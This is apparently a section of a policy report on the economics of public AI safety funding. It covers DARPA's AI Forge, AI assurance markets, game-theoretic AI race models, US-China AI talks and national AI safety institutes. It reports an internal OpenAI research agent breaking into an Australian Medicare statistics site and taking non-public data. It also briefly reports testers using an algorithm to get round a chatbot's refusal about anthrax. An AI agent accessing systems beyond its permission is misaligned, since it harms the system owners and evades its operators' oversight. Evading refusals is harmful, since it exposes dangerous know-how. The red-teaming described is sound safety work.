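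The result is AI Forge, which DARPA developed with the National Science Foundation (NSF), working closely with CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. Its guide for researchers, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), defines control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent". The problems it sets for universities include building models that recognise the limits of their competence and stop to ask for help, confining AI agents whose goals may differ from their operator's, and testing for deception. Someone worried about losing control of AI would choose to work on many of the same problems.

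The overlap is only partial, because an AI catastrophe can also result from misuse, and making a weapon follow orders reliably does not prevent someone from deliberately using it to cause a disaster.

The sums are small. According to *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, each first-round project can receive up to $1.5 million for 12 months of work. The page lists 129 participating institutions but no active projects. Even if every institution won the maximum, a round would cost about $194 million plus computing. A separate DARPA project, SABER, looks for ways to attack the AI in battlefield systems so that the armed forces can assess their weaknesses. BAE Systems won a $3.9 million SABER contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026).

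The United States plans to spend far more on the weapons themselves. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that the budget of the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group would rise from $225 million in the 2026 fiscal year to $55 billion in 2027. If AI faults destroyed 1% of what that money bought, the loss would be $550 million a year. Research that prevented a tenth of that loss would save $55 million a year, enough to pay for 36 AI Forge projects at the cap. The 1% and the tenth are invented, but a defence ministry could replace them with figures from its own accident records. On figures like these, a few dozen projects could pay for themselves even if preventing a catastrophe isn't counted as a benefit, but the savings couldn't justify a $10 billion programme.

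### Customer trust and the assurance industry

Businesses also lose money when AI fails, and some pay outside firms to check their systems. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies in the British market for AI assurance, the business of measuring and vouching for the trustworthiness of AI systems. They employ about 12,500 people and added roughly £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. The roadmap suggests that their annual contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to AI adoption. Reaching that figure would require growth of about 30% a year. Government support includes an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

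An appraisal shouldn't count the whole £1.01 billion as a gain, because most of the industry's workers would be producing something else if it didn't exist. The total is about £81,000 per worker. If these workers would have added £70,000 each in other jobs, the net gain to Britain is about £135 million. The industry also existed before the £11 million of public money was spent, so that money didn't create it.

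It is also unclear how much of this work makes AI safer. The UK government admits that the quality of what the industry sells is uncertain, and cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. Much of the demand is for ordinary checks, such as whether a system treats applicants fairly or performs as advertised. These checks are worth funding, but a model that passes them could still help someone make a biological weapon. Better assurance could therefore increase the value of AI exports without reducing the risk of catastrophe, and in that case the money for it should come from the trade budget.

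### What firms would fund anyway

If customers want reliable AI, companies already have a reason to provide it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to its model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The developer chooses how much to spend on safety and bargains with each firm over fees. Each firm then decides how much safety training to add.

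In this model, competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. The developer may invest too little, because its work makes every agency's chatbot safer but its negotiated fees capture only part of that value. The agencies would collectively be willing to pay for more safety work, but they don't when each bargains separately. This is the same problem as the wall across the flooded lane, and it gives a government some reason to fund the developer's safety work.

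However, the money may achieve less than it seems to. Suppose each agency wants 100 units of safety and the developer's AI model comes with 30, so the agency adds 70. If public research raises the AI model's own safety to 50 units, the agency adds only 50 and customers still get 100. In Tsoy's model, extra safety from the developer replaces the agencies' own work until they stop spending on safety altogether. Until then, subsidizing the agencies' safety work is more effective. Higher fines for accidents also increase safety and cost the treasury nothing, though they reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI.

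Safety rules can reduce safety if they apply to the wrong companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that a weak standard for firms that adapt a model can make the final product less safe, because the developer cuts its own safety effort and relies on those firms to meet the standard. Suitable standards for both can raise safety above what either company would provide without them. Tsoy's model, which uses different costs and adds competition between the firms, doesn't produce the backfiring effect, so a ministry shouldn't assume that a weak rule will backfire.

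Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, which companies are likely to neglect. A company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, however much damage it does. At the values used for the world coalition, the deaths of everyone on Earth would be a loss of $13,600 trillion, so the owners' financial stake in preventing them is less than a ten-thousandth of the total. Public money is therefore more likely to fund work that companies wouldn't do themselves if it goes to catastrophic risks rather than better customer service.

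DARPA makes a similar case for AI Forge, arguing that private industry underfunds the problems the programme addresses because they have no immediate commercial payoff. Joe O'Brien, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, wanted the programme to concentrate on work that industry neglects, such as how AI agents interact, and the guide does include defences for groups of agents. But a ministry that argues industry underfunds the research can't also claim a large and quick commercial return, unless the return is spread across so many firms that none would pay for the research alone.

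Displaced spending can reverse the result for the invented country's $1 billion project. If firms would have paid for half of the work anyway, public money adds only half of the $1.15 billion benefit, or $575 million. The firms also keep the $500 million they no longer have to spend. If the country's residents own half of those firms, $250 million of that is a national gain. The total is then $825 million, which is less than the project's cost, so the project fails. If residents owned all of the firms, the total would be $1.075 billion and the project would pass.

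### When reliability makes AI more powerful

Training models on people's ratings of their answers is one of the safety methods in Tsoy's paper. It also helped turn language models into chatbots that millions of people wanted to use. Research that makes AI do what people want tends to make it more useful, so it may speed up development of the dangerous systems that the spending is meant to guard against.

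The sponsors of AI Forge present this as an advantage. Erwin Gianchandani of the NSF said that it "will propel advancements in AI capabilities", and DARPA's *AI Forge* page suggests that the research could speed up adoption by companies and federal agencies. The researchers' guide includes the problem of securing models that keep learning from new data while in use. It also includes the problem of evaluating AI systems that do scientific research, including research on AI, with the stated aim of advancing those systems as well as checking them.

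The $1 billion project would be worthwhile only if this kind of harm were small. With $400 million of by-products, it needs at least $600 million of safety benefit, and its estimated safety benefit is $750 million. If faster progress in AI undid more than a fifth of that benefit, the project's costs would exceed its benefits. The by-products and the harm are also likely to grow together, since armed forces and companies gain most from reliability when it lets them hand more work to AI. An appraisal that adds a large military or commercial gain should therefore also estimate the extra risk from wider use.

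A university team with $1.5 million is unlikely to do much to speed up companies that spend billions, as a defender of the programme could point out. But the ministry then needs a reason to think so small a team will noticeably improve safety. The best available reason is that few other people are working on the problem, and this favours research on confining AI agents and detecting deception over research on models that keep learning.

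### When the results are secret

Armed forces have good reasons to hide the weaknesses of their weapons, because publishing a way to fool a battlefield system could get soldiers killed. The SABER competition set a deadline for companies to say they were preparing classified proposals, according to Granted AI, a website that lists grants. But secrecy would also stop other developers from using any better method of controlling AI that the research produced.

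In Cornes and Sandler's rule, secrecy may increase β, the private gain, while reducing γ, the contribution to everyone's safety. Suppose the invented country classifies its project, and the developers who can still use the results account for only a tenth of the risk. The safety benefit then falls from $750 million to $75 million. Even with the full $400 million of military savings, the country gets $475 million for its $1 billion. The by-product would have to be worth at least $925 million to justify the spending, and the ministry would then be funding a weapons programme that does little for safety.

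AI Forge avoids much of this problem. It funds only American universities and military academies, but GovSignals reports that the work must qualify as fundamental research and that teams should release their results under permissive open-source licences. Developers in any country, including rival states, could then use them. A defence ministry could similarly publish general methods for controlling AI and keep secret the faults it finds in particular weapons.

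## Weighing the risk of losing to a rival state

Publishing a method for controlling AI can make a rival's systems safer too, but other safety measures could help the rival win. If a government makes its developers test a model for six months before using it, a competing state can spend those months catching up. Rival dominance, in which a competing state gains a decisive lead from advanced AI, would hurt the government's own people. Even a national-only appraisal therefore has to count it as a second possible loss:

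**Net benefit = fall in the risk of catastrophe × cost of catastrophe − rise in the rival's chance of dominance × cost of dominance**

Suppose a measure cuts the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point but raises a rival state's chance of dominance by 5 points. Even before subtracting the measure's financial cost, it is worthwhile only if the rival's dominance would be less than a fifth as bad as catastrophe.

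If the deaths of all Americans are valued at $3,400 trillion, as earlier, a rival's dominance would have to cost $680 trillion, or $2 million per American, to cancel the benefit. Suppose the rival took half of America's national income for forty years. At a 3% discount rate, the loss would be about $360 trillion. Americans would then have to value their lost freedom at about another $950,000 each before the measure stopped being worthwhile. Some people would value it that highly, and there is no official price for living under a foreign power. Ministers may find it easier to say how bad dominance would be compared with catastrophe than to put a price on it.

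The measure is less valuable if the rival is careless. Suppose the rival's AI is 10 percentage points more likely than the country's own to cause a catastrophe. If the measure raises the rival's chance of winning by 5 points, it adds back half a point of risk. The net fall in risk is then half a point instead of one, and the measure is worthwhile only if the rival's dominance would be less than a tenth as bad as a catastrophe.

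### Spending that slows the country down

Much safety spending has little effect on which state wins. Governments can use new money to research how to control AI, test models already on sale and strengthen the defences of hospitals and banks without delaying the next model, except by competing for a few skilled people. Such spending barely raises the rival's chance of winning, so the ordinary cost-benefit test applies. Gan's proposal to move computing power from customers to safety research would also leave unchanged the share used to develop new models, though the developer would lose some of the revenue that pays for them.

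Protecting a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, can both keep a dangerous system from criminals and stop a rival state from stealing years of work. However, very tight security can slow a project if it drives away talented staff.

Compulsory delays, limits on the size of new models and orders to move computing power from development to safety slow a country down. How much that matters depends on the country's lead. Suppose, using invented figures, that three months of extra testing cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points. If the rival is two years behind, the delay might raise the rival's chance of dominance by only 0.3 points, and the testing is worthwhile only if dominance is less than two thirds as bad as catastrophe. If the rival is four months behind, the rise might be 4 points, and the testing is worthwhile only if dominance is less than a twentieth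 as bad. The same rule could therefore be sensible for a country with a long lead and reckless for one with a short lead.

### The case for putting the race first

President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" People who want to win this race usually have superintelligence in mind, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects it to be as decisive as nuclear weapons, so that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". Dario Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, quote Aschenbrenner, Amodei and a congressional commission that in 2024 called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI that matches people at all mental tasks.

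On this view, a country that comes second may never get another chance, and holding back doesn't make its rival hold back. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published a call to prohibit superintelligence until it could be built safely. Soon after, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to build it, with more than $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used the announcement to argue that a unilateral pause would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

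Katzke and Futerman, who oppose racing, give a good numerical version of the argument for it. Suppose American officials are about to build superintelligence and think there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. They also think there is a 20% chance that China will build it if they stop, and that this would be as bad as losing control. They should go ahead, because a 10% chance of disaster is better than a 20% chance.

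The conclusion depends heavily on treating Chinese dominance and a loss of control as equally bad. If China would also have a 10% chance of losing control, going ahead is better only if Chinese dominance is more than about 44% as bad. An official who thinks it is a quarter as bad should stop, even without a promise from China.

### Why racing may defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman accept two assumptions behind the race in order to argue against it. They suppose that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to protect themselves. They then argue that an American project would face three dangers.

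Racing China could lead to war. If the United States were about to gain the power to disarm China, Chinese leaders would have reason to attack American data centres first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. They would lack that reason if they didn't understand what was at stake, but then there would be no Chinese project to race against. Hiding the American project would be hard because it would need so much electricity, equipment and staff. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but that would mean the race was too close to leave time for safety.

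Even without a war, the United States might lose control of the AI it built. A lead is decisive only if AI improves too quickly for anyone else to catch up, and that speed would leave little time to work out how to control the system. Finally, the race might end the democracy it was meant to protect, because whoever controlled an AI able to overpower foreign armies could also overpower Congress and the courts.

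The appraisal should therefore also count war as a loss. If each life is valued at $10 million, a war that killed 30% of Americans would cost about $1,000 trillion, so each percentage point that racing adds to the probability of such a war adds about $10 trillion to the expected loss.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) are less sure that a rival would attack. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country starting a war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and that much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where the two countries might already fight.

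Rendall and colleagues also report doubts that a lead would be decisive. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence, and others expect spies to make any lead short-lived. If so, a rival is less likely to become dominant and would do less harm if it did, so the United States risks less by slowing down. Rendall and colleagues add that China doesn't yet seem set on racing to superintelligence, which would make an American delay even less risky, though Beijing could change its mind.

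Katzke and Futerman describe the choice as a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 11% likely to do the same. That threshold is low, but it depends on the payoffs, which are invented. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the threshold would rise to 50%. If racing alone were worth more than mutual restraint, each state would race whatever the other did.

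Katzke and Futerman's argument is strongest against people who expect superintelligence to be decisive, since the same belief makes war and loss of control more likely. It is weaker against an official who wants only an ordinary lead in useful technology, which they say a country can pursue without racing to superintelligence. They may also be too hopeful about checking an agreement. They expect inspectors to be able to tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, which would be difficult if a company built superintelligence by improving the models it sells to everyone.

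### What the race models assume about defeat

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the first formal model of this kind in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In the model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI, and each can gain speed by taking fewer precautions. The winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, the losing teams value that outcome anywhere from 0 to just under 1, and bitter enemies value it at 0, the same as a disaster. Competition leads teams to take fewer precautions, and knowing too much about a rival's progress can make this worse.

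Roussel and colleagues let disaster be worse than defeat. In their model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. A safe win is again worth 1. Defeat is worth less than a win but never less than zero, while catastrophe can be worse by any amount. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, and if a pausing state wins there is none. The model has four possible outcomes:

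- In Safe Harmony, both states pause because catastrophe would be so costly.
- In Preemption, both race because each fears that the other will win.
- In Trust, each will pause if it expects the other to, so both pausing and both racing are stable.
- In Subversion, the leading state pauses and the weaker one races to overtake it.

The next table applies their equations to two equally capable states, A and B, using the lower of their two example levels of technological uncertainty. The figures are not in their paper. The last column measures the harm of defeat and of catastrophe relative to a safe win.

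| Choice | Fall in the risk of catastrophe | Rise in B's chance of a safe win | A is better off if defeat is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pauses while B pauses | 12.3 points | 31.8 points | less than 39% as bad as catastrophe |
| A pauses while B races | 2.7 points | 27.0 points | less than 10% as bad |
| Both pause instead of both racing | 15.0 points | 7.5 points | less than twice as bad |

If A pauses alone, B wins about 82% of the time, and its 15% risk still applies. A gives up most of its chance of winning and makes the world only slightly safer. If both pause, the whole risk disappears and A's chance of winning barely changes.

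Suppose A's leaders think defeat would be a fifth as bad as catastrophe. They should pause if B pauses and race if B races, which is the Trust outcome. If they think defeat would be half as bad, they should race in either case, even though both countries would be better off if both paused. Only leaders who think defeat is less than a tenth as bad as catastrophe should pause whatever B does.

A long lead changes this. If A would win 90% of the time when both states race, it should pause even if B races, as long as defeat is less than about half as bad as catastrophe. B should keep racing unless defeat is less than about 21% as bad as catastrophe. Between those two thresholds, A pauses while B races, which is the Subversion outcome.

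The 15% risk is a judgement by Roussel and colleagues. They note that median forecasts of extinction are often around 5%, but chose a higher figure because at least 38% of the researchers in the large survey put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. If racing gave the same boost in speed with a risk of only 5%, the 39% in the table would fall to 13% and the 10% to 3%. The model also favours pausing by assuming that a pause removes all the danger. The case for a country slowing down alone is therefore probably weaker than the table suggests, unless it has a long lead.

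### When waiting doesn't make anyone safer

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion. In Tan's model, the race is already under way and two states are deciding whether to deploy a powerful AI or let the other go first. The payoffs are:

**Leader = (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I**

**Follower = S × π × V − (1 − π) × D**

Here V is the value of the prize, S is the follower's share of it, π (pi) is the chance that the AI is safe, D is the damage from a catastrophe and I is the cost of deploying. Each state goes first if the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. The catastrophe term, (1 − π) × D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out and gives neither state a reason to wait, however large D is.

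For example, suppose deployment costs $1 trillion, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, a catastrophe would cost each state $100 trillion, and the follower gets nothing. Each state will want to go first if the prize is worth more than $1.25 trillion. But once the risk of catastrophe is included, deploying is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than $26.25 trillion. Tan calls the gap between these figures the "suicide region". If the cost of a catastrophe doubles, the upper figure rises to $51.25 trillion and the lower one stays the same, so the region grows.

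The result follows from assuming that if one state waits, the other deploys at once with the same chance of disaster. Waiting then doesn't reduce the risk of catastrophe, so only the prospect of losing to the rival matters. If waiting gave researchers enough time to raise the chance of safety from 80% to 90%, a state would go first only for a prize worth more than $13.75 trillion.

Concern about safety can even speed up the race. If each state thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has only a 70% chance, both would hurry, because each sees another $10 trillion of benefit in going first. This could happen even though the two states can't both be right.

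Tan describes defeat as a loss of sovereignty, but in the equations the loser only misses the prize. Adding a penalty for lost sovereignty would make the race worse. In the example, any penalty above $1.25 trillion would lead a state to deploy even if the AI were worth nothing to it. Sharing the prize has the opposite effect, but the loser would have to get about 49% of it to eliminate the suicide region.

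Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, researchers associated with the RAND Corporation, in which states choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the expected harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. Officials should therefore ask how close both sides are to deployment. A government that wants restraint has more reason to negotiate early, when waiting can still lower the risk.

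### How people behave in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people respond to this kind of pressure. They paired online participants as rival technology companies and analysed the choices of 338 people. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and usually paid more. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

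A winner's chance of losing all earnings from the race rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Losers did not face this risk but missed the prize.

Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and still chose it 56% of the time when the maximum was 60% or 90%. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each, while two who always chose Unsafe would expect about 7.

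Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general taste for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In analyses they hadn't planned in advance, the best predictor of a player's choice was the opponent's last move. In one of their models, the odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high after an opponent chose it. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead.

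This experiment is weak evidence about governments, which have much more at stake than the players' few pounds and employ people to analyse such decisions. It also leaves out the shared catastrophe at the centre of Tan's model, since one player's setback didn't hurt the other. Still, the players tended to copy each other, as one would expect in a trust dilemma. They also had an advantage over governments because they could see exactly what their rival had just done.

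### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

In May 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that they had held the first round by the time President Xi visited Washington in September.

Both governments gave written accounts of the September visit. The American account is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The White House said that the leaders had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to call the technology "super intelligence" (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). It also said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S.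 and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Chinese account was more general. In it, Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue their dialogue and work together to prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026).

Bessent, the American treasury secretary, is the source for the best-known result of the November meeting in Shenzhen. He told CNBC in an interview on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. China's written account of the meeting, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer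 China-U.S. relations* (2026), records an agreement to draw up a plan for "strategic stability".

An incident channel costs little and slows neither country, so it passes the national test if it does any good. It could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Rendall and colleagues discuss the fear that a race will lead states to let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons, which keeping humans involved in military decisions would address. But none of these reported commitments limits how fast either country develops AI or lets one inspect the other's work. An American official therefore still has to plan for a rival that may be racing. Assuming equal capability and the 15% risk, pausing alone then makes sense only if defeat is less than 10% as bad as catastrophe. If inspectors could confirm that China had paused, the threshold would rise to 39%. Research on how to carry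 out such inspections would slow neither country, so a government can justify funding it without first deciding how bad defeat would be.

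## Why states without frontier developers fund AI safety institutes

Most states are not competing in the AI race between the United States and China because they have no frontier developer, a company or laboratory that builds the most capable AI models. Several of them still fund an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Singapore spends about $7.7 million a year on one, although it could read the British institute's publications for free and its people would receive only about 0.5% of the benefit from a fall in global risk.

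The institutes cost so little that even a tiny reduction in AI risk would justify the spending. Singapore's would cost $77 million over ten years, and cutting the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point is worth about $290 million to the country. The institute therefore breaks even if it lowers the risk over the decade by about 0.00027 percentage points, or 1/3,800 of a 1% risk. But nobody knows whether a small team can achieve that much, and Singapore could still rely on another country's team to do it. Ministers have mostly given other reasons for funding the institutes, and some of those reasons fit the institutes' work much better than others.

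### What the institutes do and cost

Britain's AI Security Institute received £240 million over four years, or £60 million a year, in the 2025 Spending Review (Civil Service World, *Spending Review*). Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years (Government of Canada, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2024). Australia's institute gets A$29.8 million over four years, then A$7.9 million a year, according to official briefings (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2026). The budget of Singapore's institute is about A$11 million a year, according to Weatherall (*Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, 2026).

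| Country | Average yearly budget | Main work | Developers at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £60 million, before an extra £120 million in the 2026 Budget | Tests leading models before release, funds research, informs British and allied governments | Google DeepMind, which an American company owns |
| Canada | C$10 million | Tests models, funds research, joins other institutes' tests | Cohere, which is behind the leading companies |
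| Singapore | About A$11 million | Researches testing methods and ways to make models safer | None at the frontier |
| Australia | A$7.5 million | Monitors risks, tests models and advises agencies, with no legal powers | None at the frontier |
| United States | $11 million, with $28 million requested for 2027 | Tests American models for dangerous abilities and analyses Chinese ones | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others |

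Japan and South Korea opened AI safety institutes in 2024, and India announced one in January 2025. Companies in all three countries build large language models, but the most capable models come from elsewhere. Kenya has no comparable developer, though it was a founding member of the international network of institutes.

The smaller institutes can't employ many people. If each employee costs A$250,000 a year, including computing, Australia's average budget would pay for about 30 people. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources planned four teams, which would look for emerging risks, test models, advise agencies and work with regulators. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for technology, said in *AI Safety Forum*, a July 2026 speech, that some of the staff had previously worked at the British institute and Google DeepMind.

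### Seeing models early

Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models before their developers release them, which gives the government information that published research can't provide. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts trying to make a chatbot explain how to produce anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they used a custom algorithm to get round the refusal. A government that learns of such a weakness before release can press the developer to fix it and can warn its own police and hospitals.

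Early access to models is a weaker explanation for the smaller institutes. When Canada launched its institute, officials were still deciding whether to ask for access to models before release, according to The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet. A government that wanted an institute mainly for early access would probably have decided that before the launch.

Australian officials have also advised government agencies that they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected", according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. The advice was about buying AI for cyber defence, and officials wanted agencies to fix long-neglected security basics first. An institute could still be useful for finding out what attackers can do with frontier models.

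Small states may instead fund institutes to get information from institutes abroad. In May 2026 Australia signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes that give it testing methods, expertise and intelligence on risks, according to Charlton. If some of that intelligence is confidential, it is an excludable benefit, because Britain can choose which governments receive it. A country that doesn't fund its own experts may also have nobody who can use the intelligence.

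The timing fits this explanation. Australia joined the international network in 2024, before it had an institute, so membership didn't require one. But it didn't sign the two agreements until May 2026, a month after its institute was due to open.

### The network and its division of work

The network grew out of an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and its members met in San Francisco that November. Australian officials still called it the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2025, but by February 2026 they called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

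The network's new name omits "safety", which Britain's institute had dropped from its own name a year earlier. Peter Kyle (2025), then the science secretary, told a parliamentary committee that "AI Security Institute" better reflected the body's focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. Governments that disagree about regulation can still work together on measurement, which may be why the network chose that word.

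Members run joint tests, and different institutes lead on different problems. In 2025 Singapore's institute led tests in ten languages, including Malay, Korean and Kiswahili, which showed that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. An American company has little commercial reason to check carefully whether its model refuses a dangerous request in Kiswahili, and other governments have even less reason to check, so Kenya can't count on others to do this testing. This is a good reason for Kenya, Singapore, Japan, South Korea and India to do some testing themselves, but it explains little of Australia's spending, since Australians mostly use English.

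Some members also pool money for research. Britain leads the Alignment Project, which has more than £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. In July 2025 the Canadian institute agreed a C$1 million partnership with its British counterpart to fund alignment research, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*. That is about £530,000, or about a tenth of OpenAI's contribution.

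The partnership gives Canada a part in a much larger research effort for very little money. It also means that the British institute takes research money from OpenAI, whose models it tests, which could become awkward if a test went badly for the company. When Canada announced the partnership, its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that it would help make AI systems reliable for people "here at home and around the world" (Government of Canada, 2025). An appraisal based only on the national interest would count the benefit to people in Canada but not to those elsewhere.

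Ministers have been open about wanting influence over international rules. When Australia announced its institute in November 2025, the industry minister, Tim Ayres, said it would help the country lead the development of "global norms" (*Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*). His Canadian counterpart, François-Philippe Champagne, had promised that Canada's institute would propel the country "to the forefront of global efforts to use AI responsibly" (HCAMag, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*).

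Ministers hoped that funding institutes would give them influence over standards, though they have gained less than they hoped for. A small country could benefit if common tests suit its laws and languages. But joint tests don't oblige developers to do anything, and several governments can't all lead on budgets of this size.

### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It had already failed to get unpublished data from another health agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes it as an internal agent without a public model's usual safeguards. The agent took public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or other personal information.

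OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff at the agency didn't see the email until the following afternoon, and they confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September.

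The institute found out 92 days after the breach, and 83 of those days had passed before OpenAI sent the email. The institute had no legal power to demand a report, and it didn't hear any sooner through its agreements with Britain and Canada. Testing models before release might not have helped either, because the agent was for internal use. The last nine days of delay occurred inside the Australian government, and a rule that such reports go straight to the institute could have shortened them at almost no cost.

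In November the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator could penalise companies that break safety obligations, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach, including one to consider a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models.

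The new standards would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government* (2026). Companies would have to quickly report "misaligned behavior", meaning conduct that conflicts with the developer's intentions, to the government. The government plans to introduce the laws from 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

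From the start, ministers gave protecting Australians as a reason for founding the institute. Ayres and Charlton both said in November 2025 that it would help keep Australians safe, and most of its planned work was advising Australian agencies and regulators. The institute was already operating when the breach happened, so the breach can't explain why Australia founded it. After the breach, ministers gave the institute a larger role in protecting Australians.

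Protection at home could also justify the institute's cost, even if it had no effect on global risk. If a serious AI-enabled attack on a public service would cost Australia A$500 million, the institute would cover its average yearly budget by cutting the yearly chance of such an attack by 1.5 percentage points. The Medicare breach was much less serious, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called its direct implications minor. But it showed that an overseas AI company could cause a breach without anyone in Canberra knowing.

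### Industry, allies and politics at home

Kate Chaney, an independent member of the Australian parliament, makes an industrial case for the country's AI safety institute in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (2026). Chaney wants to raise the institute's budget to A$100 million a year, about 0.014% of federal spending. In a version published under the same title in Pearls and Irritations, Chaney says this would attract leading researchers and let Australia deal directly with developers on testing and standards. On this view, countries that build a reputation early would have an advantage because others are forming the same relationships now.

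That argument supports a different institute from the one Australia has. A team of about 30 can recruit a few good people from abroad, but it can't create much of an industry. According to *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra* (Justin Hendry, 2026), technology companies that gave evidence to a Senate committee in October 2026 instead asked the government to buy from local firms and build up Australian AI, rather than rely only on American companies training their models in the country.

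Ministers more often argue that the institutes help industry by building trust in AI. Charlton argued that people won't use AI widely if they think it is unsafe, so testing it would help Australia benefit economically. This is plausible, but a customer choosing an accounting program has probably never heard of the AI Safety Institute, and their trust depends more on consumer law and on whether the product works.

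There is better evidence for standing with allies as a motive. Australia had promised at Seoul to create an institute, and Charlton said in November 2025 that the government was delivering on that promise. Officials advised that the announcement would reaffirm Australia's commitment to work with other governments on AI safety. Canadian briefing notes describe the country as acting "alongside its closest allies" (Government of Canada).

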